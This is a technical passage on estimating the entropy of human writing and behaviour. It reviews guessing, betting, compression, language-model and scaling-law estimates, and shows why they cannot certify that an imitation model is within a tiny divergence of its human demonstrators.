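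*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports that, on the same text, the openly released OLMo2 model with one billion parameters had a loss of 1.056 nats per byte and the one with seven billion had a loss of 0.792. Over 40,000 bytes, the smaller model's divergence from the human writers is therefore at least about 10,500 nats. This bound assumes that the larger model has not memorised the test text, which would lower its loss and exaggerate the difference.

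The better model can be a small modification of the worse one. A tokenizer splits any text into tokens in one standard way, but the OLMo2 models give some probability to tokens that would make the split non-standard. Excluding such tokens lowered the larger model's loss by 0.000208 nats per byte, with a reported uncertainty of 0.000011. The difference can be measured this precisely because both versions score the same tokens, so most of the humans' unpredictability cancels along with the entropy. Over 40,000 bytes the bound is about 8 nats, eight million times the target. Much of this difference is probably harmless, because a non-standard split can spell out the same text.

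Comparing two models with equal losses can also provide evidence that at least one misses the target. Kishino and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that differed only in the random seed used for training. They estimated the divergence between copies at about 0.12 bits per byte, or about 80 nats for a text of average length in their sample. If two copies both met the target, each would be within a total variation distance of 0.0007 of the human writers, so the copies would be within 0.0014 of each other. An estimate of 80 nats is very hard to reconcile with such a small distance, so at least one copy almost certainly misses the target by a wide margin. Since only the seed differs, both probably do.

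None of these comparisons can show that a model is close to the demonstrator. There is no better model to compare the best available one with, so the lower bound on its distance from the demonstrator is zero until someone finds an improvement. A long search that finds no improvement is some evidence of closeness, but only for the kinds of error the search could have corrected.

### Histories written by people

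Held-out loss measures how well a network predicts what comes next in human writing, but in use the network continues from its own earlier output. An imitator that met the target would hardly ever produce text that no human would write. Real language models diverge from humans much more, so they can predict human text well and still drift away from human-like writing when continuing from their own output.

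Comparing the network's average loss on its own text with its average loss on human text can reveal this drift, because the two would be equal if Q equalled P. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, made this comparison in four families of models released in 2023 and 2024, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs from 128 tokens of human context. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the document went on, while the average loss on the models' own text, which is its entropy per token, kept rising. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had earlier reported the same rise in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

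Larger models were only slightly better on ordinary text. In the trends Cao and colleagues fitted, a model ten times larger has a gap about 11 per cent smaller on prose and about half as large on code. They suggest that a model occasionally produces a token it saw only once or twice in training, then continues badly from the unfamiliar context. Human text contains so many rare words and ideas that adding training data reduces this problem very slowly.

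Developers usually control the drift by *truncation*, which excludes tokens the network assigns low probability from sampling. Truncation makes long outputs more coherent, but it gives probability zero to some tokens that people write, so the forward divergence becomes infinite. A loss measured without truncation therefore describes a different policy from the one customers use.

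## Estimating the entropy of human language and behaviour

Researchers have been estimating the entropy of English since the mid-twentieth century, usually to study language or to judge data compression methods. Nearly every method yields an upper bound on the entropy, but an evaluator who subtracts an entropy estimate from a network's held-out loss needs a lower bound to give a safety guarantee.

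### Guessing the next letter

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Claude Shannon, 1951) estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game. A person reads the start of an unfamiliar passage, written with only the 26 letters and the space, and guesses the next character until they get it right. The experimenter records the number of guesses. In one sample of 102 characters, the person guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

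To get an upper bound, Shannon imagined that the guesser has an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list of guess counts, the twin could rebuild the passage letter by letter, so the counts hold as much information as the text. Let q_i be the fraction of letters that took i guesses. The entropy per letter is then at most

−Σ q_i log₂ q_i,

which is the entropy the counts would have if each were independent of what came before. Any dependence lowers it. The argument holds however badly the person guesses.

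The lower bound is

Σ i (q_i − q_(i+1)) log₂ i.

The derivation of Shannon's lower bound starts with the true probabilities of the next letter given the text so far, listed from largest to smallest. Any such list is a weighted mixture of even choices among the most likely one, two, three or more letters. For example, the refund employee's probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 combine always granting the refund (weight 0.5), choosing evenly between granting and refusing (weight 0.2), and choosing evenly among all three replies (weight 0.3). An even choice among i options has entropy log i, and a mixture has at least the weighted average entropy of its parts. In the refund example, that average is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 3 = 0.47 nats, well below the true entropy of 0.80 nats. Averaging this bound over all histories gives Shannon's formula, provided that the guesser always guesses in the true order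 of probability.

No person guesses in perfect order of probability, and mistakes in the order raise the value the formula gives. Someone who guessed the employee's replies in random order would be right equally often at the first, second and third attempt, and the formula would give ln 3, or 1.10 nats, as a "lower bound" on an entropy of 0.80 nats. Shannon knew of this problem, and his rough calculations suggested that the bound was loose enough to more than offset human error, but he did not prove it. It is provably impossible to certify a high entropy from samples alone, so any lower bound must rely on some assumption.

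Shannon took his passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. Given 100 letters of context, the guesser named the next letter correctly on the first try in 80 cases out of 100, and the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that the only guesser was Shannon's wife. Smaller studies it reviews repeated the game with other people and books and found upper bounds between about 1.6 and 3.0 bits per character.

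Ren and colleagues ran the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people for 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured was 1.407 bits per character, for the 70th character of a sentence. They fitted a curve to the bounds and extrapolated it to unlimited context, which gave 1.22 bits per character. The extrapolated figure is not a bound, because nobody knows whether the curve has the right shape.

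Their data also suggest that Shannon's sample of a hundred predictions for each context length may have been too small. A stable estimate may need around a thousand. Smaller samples tend to give estimates that are too low, because they miss many of the rare letters that take fifteen or twenty guesses. In the online experiment, the researchers could not stop participants from searching for the sentence on the web. Looking up the answer invalidates even the upper bound, just as leaked test text does for a network.

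### Betting on the next letter

A guess count shows only how the person ranked the letters. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of an "e" and someone who is 40 per cent sure both guess "e" first. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King published a version of the guessing game that recovers the probabilities. The player starts with one unit of money and divides all of it among the 27 characters. The stake on the correct character pays 27 for 1, and the player loses the other stakes. The player then divides the winnings in the same way for the next character.

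If the player puts a fraction b of the money on the character that turns up, the money grows by a factor of 27b. After n characters the player has S_n units, and taking logarithms gives

average surprise = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S_n.

A player with an average surprise of 1.3 bits per letter multiplies their money by about 11 per letter. The average surprise is the player's cross-entropy, so betting gives an upper bound on the entropy but no lower bound.

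Ren and colleagues report that twelve people who bet on passages from the Jefferson biography had individual results ranging from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two people who bet on longer passages from a psychology book reached 1.26 and 1.30. Pooling the bets on the biography gave 1.25, the figure that *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) cites. Since the twelve people bet on the same book, the spread in their results shows how much each figure depends on the person betting rather than on the text.

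The method is also exhausting. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up before the end. The computer scientist Mahoney adds that people tend to set some probabilities artificially high.

### Compressing large collections of text

A compression program also predicts text. It saves bits by giving shorter codes to likelier continuations, and no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. The compressed size per character is therefore an upper bound on the entropy per character, and a computer can measure it on far more text than people could work through by guessing.

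Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, compressed 20 collections of text in English, French, Russian, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, the largest of them 7.8 gigabytes. They first tested several programs on simulated coin flips, where the entropy is exactly 1 bit per flip. PPM, which predicts each character from the longest recent context it has seen before, compressed the flips to very nearly 1 bit each, while the family of programs that includes zip stayed well above that. PPM also produced the smallest files for newspaper text, so they used it throughout.

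A compressor starts without a model of the language and has to learn one from the file, so the bits per character keep falling as the file grows. Takahira and colleagues fitted this decline with exp(A n^(β−1) + c), where n is the length of the text and A, β and c are adjustable, and took the limit e^c as the rate for infinite text. The limits were about 20 per cent below the measured rates and depended on the writing system, but β, which governs how fast the compressor learns, was nearly the same in all six languages.

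Extrapolation of this kind can go wrong without warning. For the collected works of Shakespeare, Takahira and colleagues cite one earlier study that compressed the text to 1.45 bits per character and another that extrapolated a limit of about 1.7. The limit for infinite text should be below every rate a compressor has achieved on the text, so unless the two studies prepared the text differently, the extrapolated limit was too high by at least 0.25 bits per character.

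### Language models as estimators

Trained language models predict text better than people or compression programs do, and they can use much longer contexts. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, scored nine collections of text with four models of one to eight billion parameters (OLMo 2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and one they trained themselves). For each position in a text they calculated the *code length*, the average negative log probability the model gives to the next token based on everything before it, converted to characters. Like any cross-entropy, it is an upper bound on the conditional entropy at that position.

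On C4, a large collection of web pages, the code length after 100 characters fell within Shannon's bounds. But it kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest contexts tested, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models gave almost identical code lengths beyond 1,000 characters. Wikipedia articles showed the same continuing decline. Poetry was much harder to predict, and its code length seemed to reach a plateau.

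Part of the decline came from tokens that the models could predict with near certainty given enough of the preceding text. Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a model, by counting how often pairs of characters occurred a given distance apart. In C4 they found a small statistical dependence between characters thousands of places apart. The falling code length therefore probably reflects something in the texts, though they leave open whether the differences between genres come from the writing or from the models' training data.

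A model's loss can match the average entropy of its predictions even when those predictions differ from human behaviour. For three of the four models, the average entropy of the predicted distribution was close to the code length in long contexts, as it would be if the models were nearly perfect, but Scheibner and colleagues caution that there are other explanations. For example, an imitator that gave each of the refund employee's three replies a probability of one third would have an entropy and a loss of ln 3, but its divergence from the employee would be 0.30 nats.

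In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 925 Reddit stories. They plotted each story's total surprise against its length, and the slope of the fitted line was 2.56 nats per token, which is also an upper bound.

Zhong and colleagues also offer a theory of where the entropy comes from. They had a language model turn each story into a tree by dividing it into a few meaningful parts, then dividing those parts again, down to single words or short phrases. A simple model of random trees with up to four branches at each split has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured loss. If the trees from real stories were proven to be this unpredictable, and the text alone determined the tree, the trees' entropy would be a lower bound on the entropy of the text, because nothing computed from a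 text can have more entropy than the text itself. But Zhong and colleagues showed only that the sizes of the parts at each level match the random model, and trees can have the right distribution of sizes while being much more predictable in other respects.

An entropy estimate can easily become circular, as the one by Kishino and colleagues shows. They needed a reference value for the entropy of 10,000 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text, and used the lowest average loss among their models, about 0.71 bits per byte. They explain that this is an upper bound, and a fair approximation if at least one model is close to the truth. But subtracting it from the best model's loss would give a divergence of exactly zero, however poor that model was. Choosing the lowest loss also favours any model that has memorised some of the texts. Other researchers fit a curve to the losses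 of increasingly large models and extrapolate it to a floor, so their estimates depend on the curve.

Two estimates from 2026 come from counting which characters follow which strings, without using a predictor. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.77 bits per character for prose from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Its method discards strings that occur too rarely and merges those with similar continuations. Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, extrapolated from contexts of up to six characters and obtained 0.716 bits per word for written American English, several times lower than the other methods imply. Scharringhausen acknowledges that a few million words are too little text for counting contexts even four characters long. For some sets of machine-written text, the fitted entropy was negative, which is impossible. An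 estimate extrapolated from sparse counts can be too high or too low.

### The estimates in one unit

The table converts the main English figures to nats per episode, at four characters per token and one byte per character.

| Estimate | Text | Reported figure | Nats per episode | Relation to the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, guessing | Biography | 0.6 bits per character | 16,600 | Lower bound for an ideal guesser |
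| Shannon, guessing | Biography | 1.3 bits per character | 36,000 | Upper bound |
| Cover and King, betting | Same biography | 1.25 bits per character | 34,700 | Upper bound |
| Ren and colleagues, measured | Newspaper | 1.407 bits per character | 39,000 | Upper bound |
| Ren and colleagues, extrapolated | Newspaper | 1.22 bits per character | 33,800 | Not a bound |
| Compression, cited by Takahira and colleagues | Shakespeare | 1.45 bits per character | 40,200 | Upper bound |
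| Zhong and colleagues, language model | Reddit stories | 2.56 nats per token | 25,600 | Upper bound |
| Kishino and colleagues, best of many models | Mixed texts | 0.71 bits per byte | 19,700 | Upper bound, barring memorised text |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, counting | Old books | 0.77 bits per character | 21,300 | Not a bound |

Some of the spread comes from the predictors, since a trained network predicts text better than a person or a compression program and so gives a lower estimate. The texts also differ. Shannon noticed that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were harder to guess than ordinary literary prose, and Zhong and colleagues found lower rates for children's stories than for adult fiction. The older experiments also removed punctuation and capital letters, which carry some information.

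Even the conversion from nats per token to bits per character is uncertain, because it depends on the kind of text. In Scheibner and colleagues' count, Llama 3.2 averages 3.9 characters per token on a collection of poetry and 4.8 on web pages, so the same 2.56 nats per token could be 0.95 bits per character or 0.77. A difference of 0.01 bits per character is 277 nats per episode. Meeting the target would require an estimate correct to about ten decimal places, but the published figures differ in the first decimal place.

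If an evaluator accepted Shannon's lower bound anyway and applied it to Kishino and colleagues' texts, the best model's divergence would be at most 0.71 − 0.60 = 0.11 bits per byte, or about 3,000 nats per episode. This upper bound is lower than the 19,700 nats that follow from the loss alone, but still three billion times the target. It is also invalid for most of the episode, because Shannon's lower bound is for a reader who has seen 100 letters, and the conditional entropy falls as the reader sees more.

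### Does the entropy rate fall to zero?

In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's data and started a dispute over how far uncertainty about the next letter falls as more of the preceding text is known. Shannon thought this uncertainty was close to its final level after about 100 letters. Hilberg argued that the data fitted a decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding letters. If that decline continued forever, the entropy rate would be zero. The total information in a text would still grow with its length, but only as the square root, so each additional page would add less than the one before.

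Takahira and colleagues present their positive limits as a refutation of a zero entropy rate, but the function they fitted is an exponential, which is positive for any values of A, β and c, so it could never have returned a limit of exactly zero. Their better argument is that the fitted limits are far from zero and that the function follows the data more closely than its rivals do. Scheibner and colleagues consider their curves consistent with a zero rate, although the decline they measured is much slower than Hilberg's formula predicts from short contexts. They also discuss the possibility that the code length is falling because the model is still getting better at inferring some overall theme of the text, and will level off once it has inferred it. To fit their data, the entropy remaining at that point would have to be less than half a bit per character, which is below Shannon's lower bound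 for 100 letters.

No finite experiment can determine the limit of conditional entropy in infinite text, but an evaluator does not need that limit. An episode has a definite length, and its entropy is the sum of the conditional entropies at each position. That sum depends heavily on how the conditional entropy declines. Suppose it is 1 bit per character after 100 characters. If it stays there, an episode of 40,000 characters has about 27,700 nats of entropy. If it falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters, the episode has about 2,800 nats. The decline measured in language models suggests a value between these two, but code lengths are only upper bounds on entropy, so they cannot rule out the lower value.

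### Whose behaviour, and what the observer knows

All these methods treat English as if it had a single source with one entropy rate. Takahira and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that different written sources in the same language have somewhat different rates, and they describe language as "somewhat nonergodic". A source is *ergodic* if one sufficiently long sample reveals the statistics of the whole. Even a thousand novels by one author would reveal little about other people's writing habits.

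The entropy of a population's writing is therefore higher than the average of its members' entropies, because someone predicting an episode by an unknown writer has to work out who is writing as well as what comes next. The difference is at most the entropy of the writer's identity, which is ln(8 × 10^9), or about 23 nats, for a writer drawn at random from eight billion people. Spread over 10,000 tokens, this is too little for any of the methods above to detect, but it is 23 million times the target. Changing the demonstrator from one employee to the whole staff changes the entropy by far more than the guarantee allows.

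The entropy depends just as much on what the observer can see. Suppose half of all refund requests include an order number. When it is there, the employee grants the refund 95 per cent of the time, refuses 4 per cent and asks for a receipt 1 per cent. When it is missing, the figures are 45, 36 and 19 per cent. Overall, these average to 70, 20 and 10 per cent, with an entropy of 0.80 nats, but for an observer who can see the order number the average entropy is only 0.63 nats. An imitator that also sees it could reach a loss of 0.65 nats. Subtracting 0.63 from that loss gives the correct divergence of 0.02 nats. Subtracting 0.80 would give −0.15 nats, which is impossible because a divergence cannot be negative.

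### The predictability of human movement

The same difficulties arise outside language. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) used three months of mobile-phone records from 50,000 people to measure how predictable their movements are. They divided each person's record into hours, noted the nearest phone mast in each hour, and estimated the entropy of the resulting sequence from the lengths of its recurring patterns, which compression programs also use. The entropy was typically about 0.8 bits per hour.

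They then converted entropy into predictability with *Fano's inequality*. If a person has N possible locations and an entropy of S bits per hour, no method can predict the next location correctly more often than a fraction Π of the time, where

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂ (1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂ (N − 1).

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and the last allows for every other location being equally likely when it is wrong. For S = 0.8 and N = 75, the solution is 0.93, which Song and colleagues reported as the typical limit for the people in their data.

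Xu, Yin and colleagues (2019) found in *On Predictability of Time Series* that researchers who adopted the method had often mixed up units. The original description was ambiguous, and some calculated the entropy with natural logarithms and then put it into the formula above, which uses base 2. This error makes people look more predictable than they are. With 75 locations and a true entropy of 3 bits, it raises the calculated limit on predictability from about two-thirds to 79 per cent. Xu and colleagues also showed that the pattern-length estimate is inaccurate for highly random sequences.

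The formula also set the limit on predictability too high, because it counted all of a person's usual locations as possible next stops, and nobody can reach them all within an hour. In *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility*, Smith, Wieser and colleagues (2014) counted only the places a person could reach in one time step. Using satellite positioning data and squares about 100 metres wide, they found limits 11 to 24 per cent lower than the earlier method gave. The limit also changed with the size of the squares and the length of the time step, which the researchers chose, so it does not depend on the person's behaviour alone.

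Even the corrected figures would be too imprecise for an imitator of someone's movements. At 0.8 bits per hour, a week of movement has about 93 nats of entropy, and a 1 per cent error is almost a million times the allowance for a whole episode.

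## Inferring the entropy from how loss falls with scale

Larger networks trained on more text have lower losses, but each reduction takes more computing power than the last. If the losses are levelling off towards some value, an evaluator could estimate that value from the curve of loss against scale and use it as the entropy of the human writers, even if no network has reached it. This estimate is an extrapolation, so it could be too high or too low.

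The usual formula, called a *scaling law*, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the held-out loss, N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers train many networks with different N and D, then look for the values of E, A, B, α and β that best match the measured losses. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches the *floor* E.

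Suppose three networks are all large enough that size doesn't matter, and each was trained on ten times as much text as the one before. Their losses are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.70 bits per byte. Subtracting 0.60 leaves 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, which shrink by the same factor at each step, as the formula requires, so E is 0.60. If the third loss were 0.71, E would be 0.636, so an error of 0.01 in the third loss changes the estimate of E by almost 0.04.

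In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) proposed that E estimates the entropy of the data and that the remaining terms estimate the forward KL divergence. To do this, they assume that an infinitely large transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could match the data distribution exactly given unlimited data.

Henighan and colleagues' strongest evidence came from photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. One fit against network size and another against computing power gave floors of 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token, and the largest networks came close to them. The first fit puts a billion-parameter network about 0.02 nats per token above the floor, or about 4 nats for a 192-token image. They suggest that such networks may be nearly perfect models of these images, but 4 nats is four million times the target of 10^-6 nats per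 episode.

The method worked less well for other kinds of data. For computer-generated mathematics problems, the two fits gave floors of 0.28 and 0.14, a discrepancy that Henighan and colleagues suspect may come from a detail of the training. For language, the formula they reported had no floor, and they concluded that even the largest language models could not yet provide a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

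### Two floors from the Chinchilla experiments

The best-known floor for language comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 networks of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Their result is called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a 70-billion-parameter model they trained by following it. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) interpret the law's constant term as the entropy of language, assuming that networks would learn the distribution perfectly in the limit.

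*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss. It fitted the same formula to them and got different constants. The last row of the table applies each formula to a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and counts all loss above the floor as divergence.

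| | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E, nats per token | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Network-size term | 406.4 / N^0.3392 | 482.01 / N^0.3478 |
| Data term | 410.7 / D^0.2849 | 2,085.43 / D^0.3658 |
| Implied divergence, nats per episode | 2,270 | 1,570 |

The two floors differ by 0.124 nats per token, or about 1,240 nats per episode. Most of the disagreement arose because the original team averaged the fitting errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the search for the best constants stop too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their paper.

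The early stopping also made the original error bars much too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that it would take about 600,000 training runs to get an interval as narrow as the published one for the exponent that determines how to divide computing power between network size and data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a separate re-fit to 115 points from a Chinchilla chart, which gave an interval for this exponent more than forty times as wide as the original. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats per token, or 300 nats per episode.

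### Floors estimated with recent models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimated loss floors for a study of how much separately trained networks disagree. They extrapolated the losses of publicly released models on educational web pages, with at most 512 bytes of preceding text visible, to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The lowest loss they measured under these conditions was 0.638, for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682.

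If 0.593 were the entropy, Kimi-K2-Base would have a divergence of 0.044 bits per byte. Over 40,000 bytes, that is about 1,800 bits, or 1,200 nats, which is more than a billion times the target. This calculation assumes the model predicts the whole episode with only 512 bytes of context. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the divergence would be about 2,500 nats.

The losses do little to determine the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained their own small networks, with 78 combinations of size and amount of data, and fitted scaling laws to their losses. The typical error of the fit was 0.0193 bits per byte with the floor fixed at 0.593, 0.0200 with it fixed at 0.638, and 0.0191 when the floor was fitted along with the rest of the law. The fits are almost equally good, but a floor of 0.593 implies that Kimi-K2-Base is 1,200 nats from the human writers, while a floor of 0.638 implies that it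 matches them perfectly.

For web pages collected in August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a single floor to 28 groups of models from five families, and let each family approach it at its own rate. They tried other floors, refitting the rest of the formula each time, and kept every floor whose squared error was at most about 26 per cent above the minimum. The best floor was 0.317 nats per byte, and the floors they kept ranged from 0.260 to 0.352. They lowered the top of this range to 0.334, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had reached that loss and the entropy cannot be higher. The best floor implies that this model has a divergence of about 660 nats per episode, but the range allows anything from zero to 2,900. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results, although their measurements of disagreement do not depend on it.

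A fitted floor can also be higher than losses that models have already reached. In one comparison on the C4 web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a floor of 0.4365 nats per byte from an earlier fit. Two of the models they tested (DeepSeek-V3-Base at 0.4304 and GLM-4.5-Base at 0.4174) have lower losses on C4. Unless these models memorised some of the text, the floor was too high by at least 760 nats per episode.

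### Other curves through the same losses

The floor depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and measured losses may not reveal which shape is right. The three losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.70 fit the usual formula exactly, but they also fit

L = 0.40 + 1.2/(k + 2),

where k is the number of tenfold increases in data since the first network. This curve has a floor of 0.40 instead of 0.60, a difference of about 5,500 nats per episode. For a fourth network, the two curves predict losses of 0.65 and 0.64, so another expensive training run might not settle which is correct.

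The shape of the curve is not settled in theory either. Majumdar derives a scaling law in which the excess loss depends on whichever is scarcer, data or network size, instead of being the sum of a term for each. The two laws have the same form when data and network size grow in balance, but can give different floors when fitted to training runs where they don't.

Even with an agreed formula, very different constants can fit the same data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data and runs for Meta's Llama 3. The standard procedure starts a search from many initial guesses and keeps the best result. They looked for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. The most extreme alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146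 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss.

Some of this ambiguity comes from incomplete searches, which left the fitting error 2 to 180 per cent above its minimum. But in an artificial data set, two fits within 1 per cent of the minimum differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm that finds the full range of predictions from near-optimal fits at any chosen scale. This range does not include uncertainty about whether the assumed formula is correct.

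### Limits of the networks

Even a perfectly measured floor could be a limit of the networks instead of the entropy of the writers. For example, suppose a family of models ignores context and predicts every token from its overall frequency. As the training data grow, their loss levels off at the entropy of those frequencies, which is far above the entropy of the next token given the preceding text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that such a model is perfectly *calibrated* (its probabilities match how often things happen), so a calibration test would not expose the problem.

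Transformers use context far better, but they may share weaknesses that scaling does not remove. Combining models reveals only the errors they do not share. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled the predictions of three 9.7-billion-parameter models trained from different random seeds, the loss fell from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte. The average model must therefore be at least 430 nats per episode from the human writers, whatever the floor is. If the floor is at the top of its permitted range, disagreement between the models accounts for only about a seventh of the excess loss. The rest is error that the models share, and any part of it that does not shrink with scale is included in the fitted entropy.

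Limited computation could produce this kind of error. Suppose a text contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and later states the smaller prime. The prime's digits have no entropy given the earlier text, because the product determines them. But no known method can factor such numbers on ordinary computers in any reasonable time, so any network anyone could build would have a total loss of about 700 nats on those digits. Scaling up would not reduce this loss, so the fitted floor would count it as entropy, although it is part of the divergence. If one episode in 700 million contained such a passage, the loss would use up the whole allowance.

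Factoring is an extreme case, but people often write down in one sentence what took them hours of thought or a long computer calculation. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token may be unable to work out a result that the earlier text determines. The extrapolation could also fail even if Henighan and colleagues' assumption is true. If some abilities appear only in networks far larger than any in the data, the measured losses won't reflect the improvement those abilities bring. In all these cases the floor is higher than the entropy, which makes the imitator look closer to the humans than it is.

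### Predicting the curve from the text

The method would be more reliable if theory could supply part of the curve. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for training data from two properties of the text. The first is that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). This β is not the exponent in the Chinchilla formula. With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P, so a network can detect dependencies only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). The second property is that the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens approaches its final value as n^(−γ). Substituting the greatest detectable distance for n gives an excess loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

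The theory predicts exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Both match the losses of networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on these texts. If the floor in this theory is the true entropy rate and networks do learn this way, we have reason to expect the loss curve to level off at the entropy rather than above it.

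This is the best support the method has, but the theory predicts only how fast the loss approaches the floor, not where the floor is. Cagnetta and colleagues match the measured losses without subtracting a floor, so their experiments do not show that the floor is above zero. Their networks also used only a few tens of tokens of context. An approximate exponent would not be enough either. The uncertainty for TinyStories is about 7 per cent, and an error of that size in the three-network example would move the floor by 0.01 bits per byte, or about 290 nats per episode.

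### How accurate the floor would have to be

The tolerable error depends on the purpose. To estimate the 1,570 nats in the table to within 10 per cent, an evaluator would need to know E to within 0.016 nats per token, about half the standard error of the re-fit. More training runs could reduce the error that far, provided the formula is right and the floor is the entropy.

Certifying the target would require an error in E of at most 10^-10 nats per token, even if the loss were known exactly. The standard error of the re-fit is 300 million times larger. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so reaching 10^-10 would take about 2 × 10^19 training runs.

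Even if E were known exactly, existing networks would not meet the target. According to the re-fit, reaching an excess loss of 10^-10 nats per token, split equally between the two terms, would require about 2 × 10^37 parameters and a similar number of training tokens. With the original constants, it would require about 10^38 parameters and 2 × 10^45 tokens. If the Chinchilla formula holds and its floor is the entropy, no network that anyone could train this way would be close enough to its demonstrators.

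## Why samples alone cannot certify a high entropy

A scaling law gives the entropy only if the assumed curve is right and its floor is the entropy. An evaluator who assumes nothing about the humans and relies on recorded behaviour alone would need an upper bound on the cross-entropy and a lower bound on the entropy. Samples can supply the upper bound, but they cannot supply a useful lower bound for anything longer than a short reply.

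Developers can estimate the upper bound by averaging the imitator's surprise over samples. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use the standard result that if the surprise of a sample always lies between 0 and F nats, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N independent samples is within F√(ln(2/δ) / 2N) of the true cross-entropy. Developers can enforce such a limit by mixing a uniform distribution over tokens into the imitator's predictions. With a weight of one in a thousand on the uniform distribution and a vocabulary of 50,000, no token can have a surprise above ln(50 million), or 17.7 nats, so F is 177 for a 10-token reply. A million independent replies then determine the cross-entropy to within 0.29 nats with 99 per cent confidence.

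### The limit on certified entropy

For the lower bound, consider any method that takes N independent samples and returns a number B. The method is *distribution-free* if B is at most the true entropy with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the samples came from. McAllester and Stratos's Theorem 4.1 concerns methods that use the repeat counts, meaning how many different outcomes appeared once, how many appeared twice, and so on. For any distribution, any N of at least 50 and any k of at least 2, such a method returns

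B ≤ ln(2kN²)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. The number k is not a property of the data. A larger k raises the limit slightly and makes exceptions to it rarer. With k = 100 the limit is 5.3 + 2 ln N nats, and the probability of exceeding it is at most δ + 0.0101. Doubling the number of samples raises the limit by only 1.4 nats.

The proof constructs a second distribution with low entropy that gives almost the same repeat counts. If the original distribution has at most 2kN² possible outcomes, its entropy is already at most ln(2kN²), so no second distribution is needed. Otherwise, the proof keeps the kN² most likely outcomes as they are and replaces the rest with kN² outcomes that share their total probability equally. The new distribution has 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), however large the original entropy was.

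In both distributions, every tail outcome has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). N samples contain about N²/2 pairs, so the probability that some pair shares a tail outcome is at most about 1/(2k). If no pair does, every tail outcome in the sample appears exactly once, and the repeat counts can't show whether the tail was replaced. A valid method must almost always return at most ln(2kN²) for the low-entropy distribution, so it must almost always do so for the original too.

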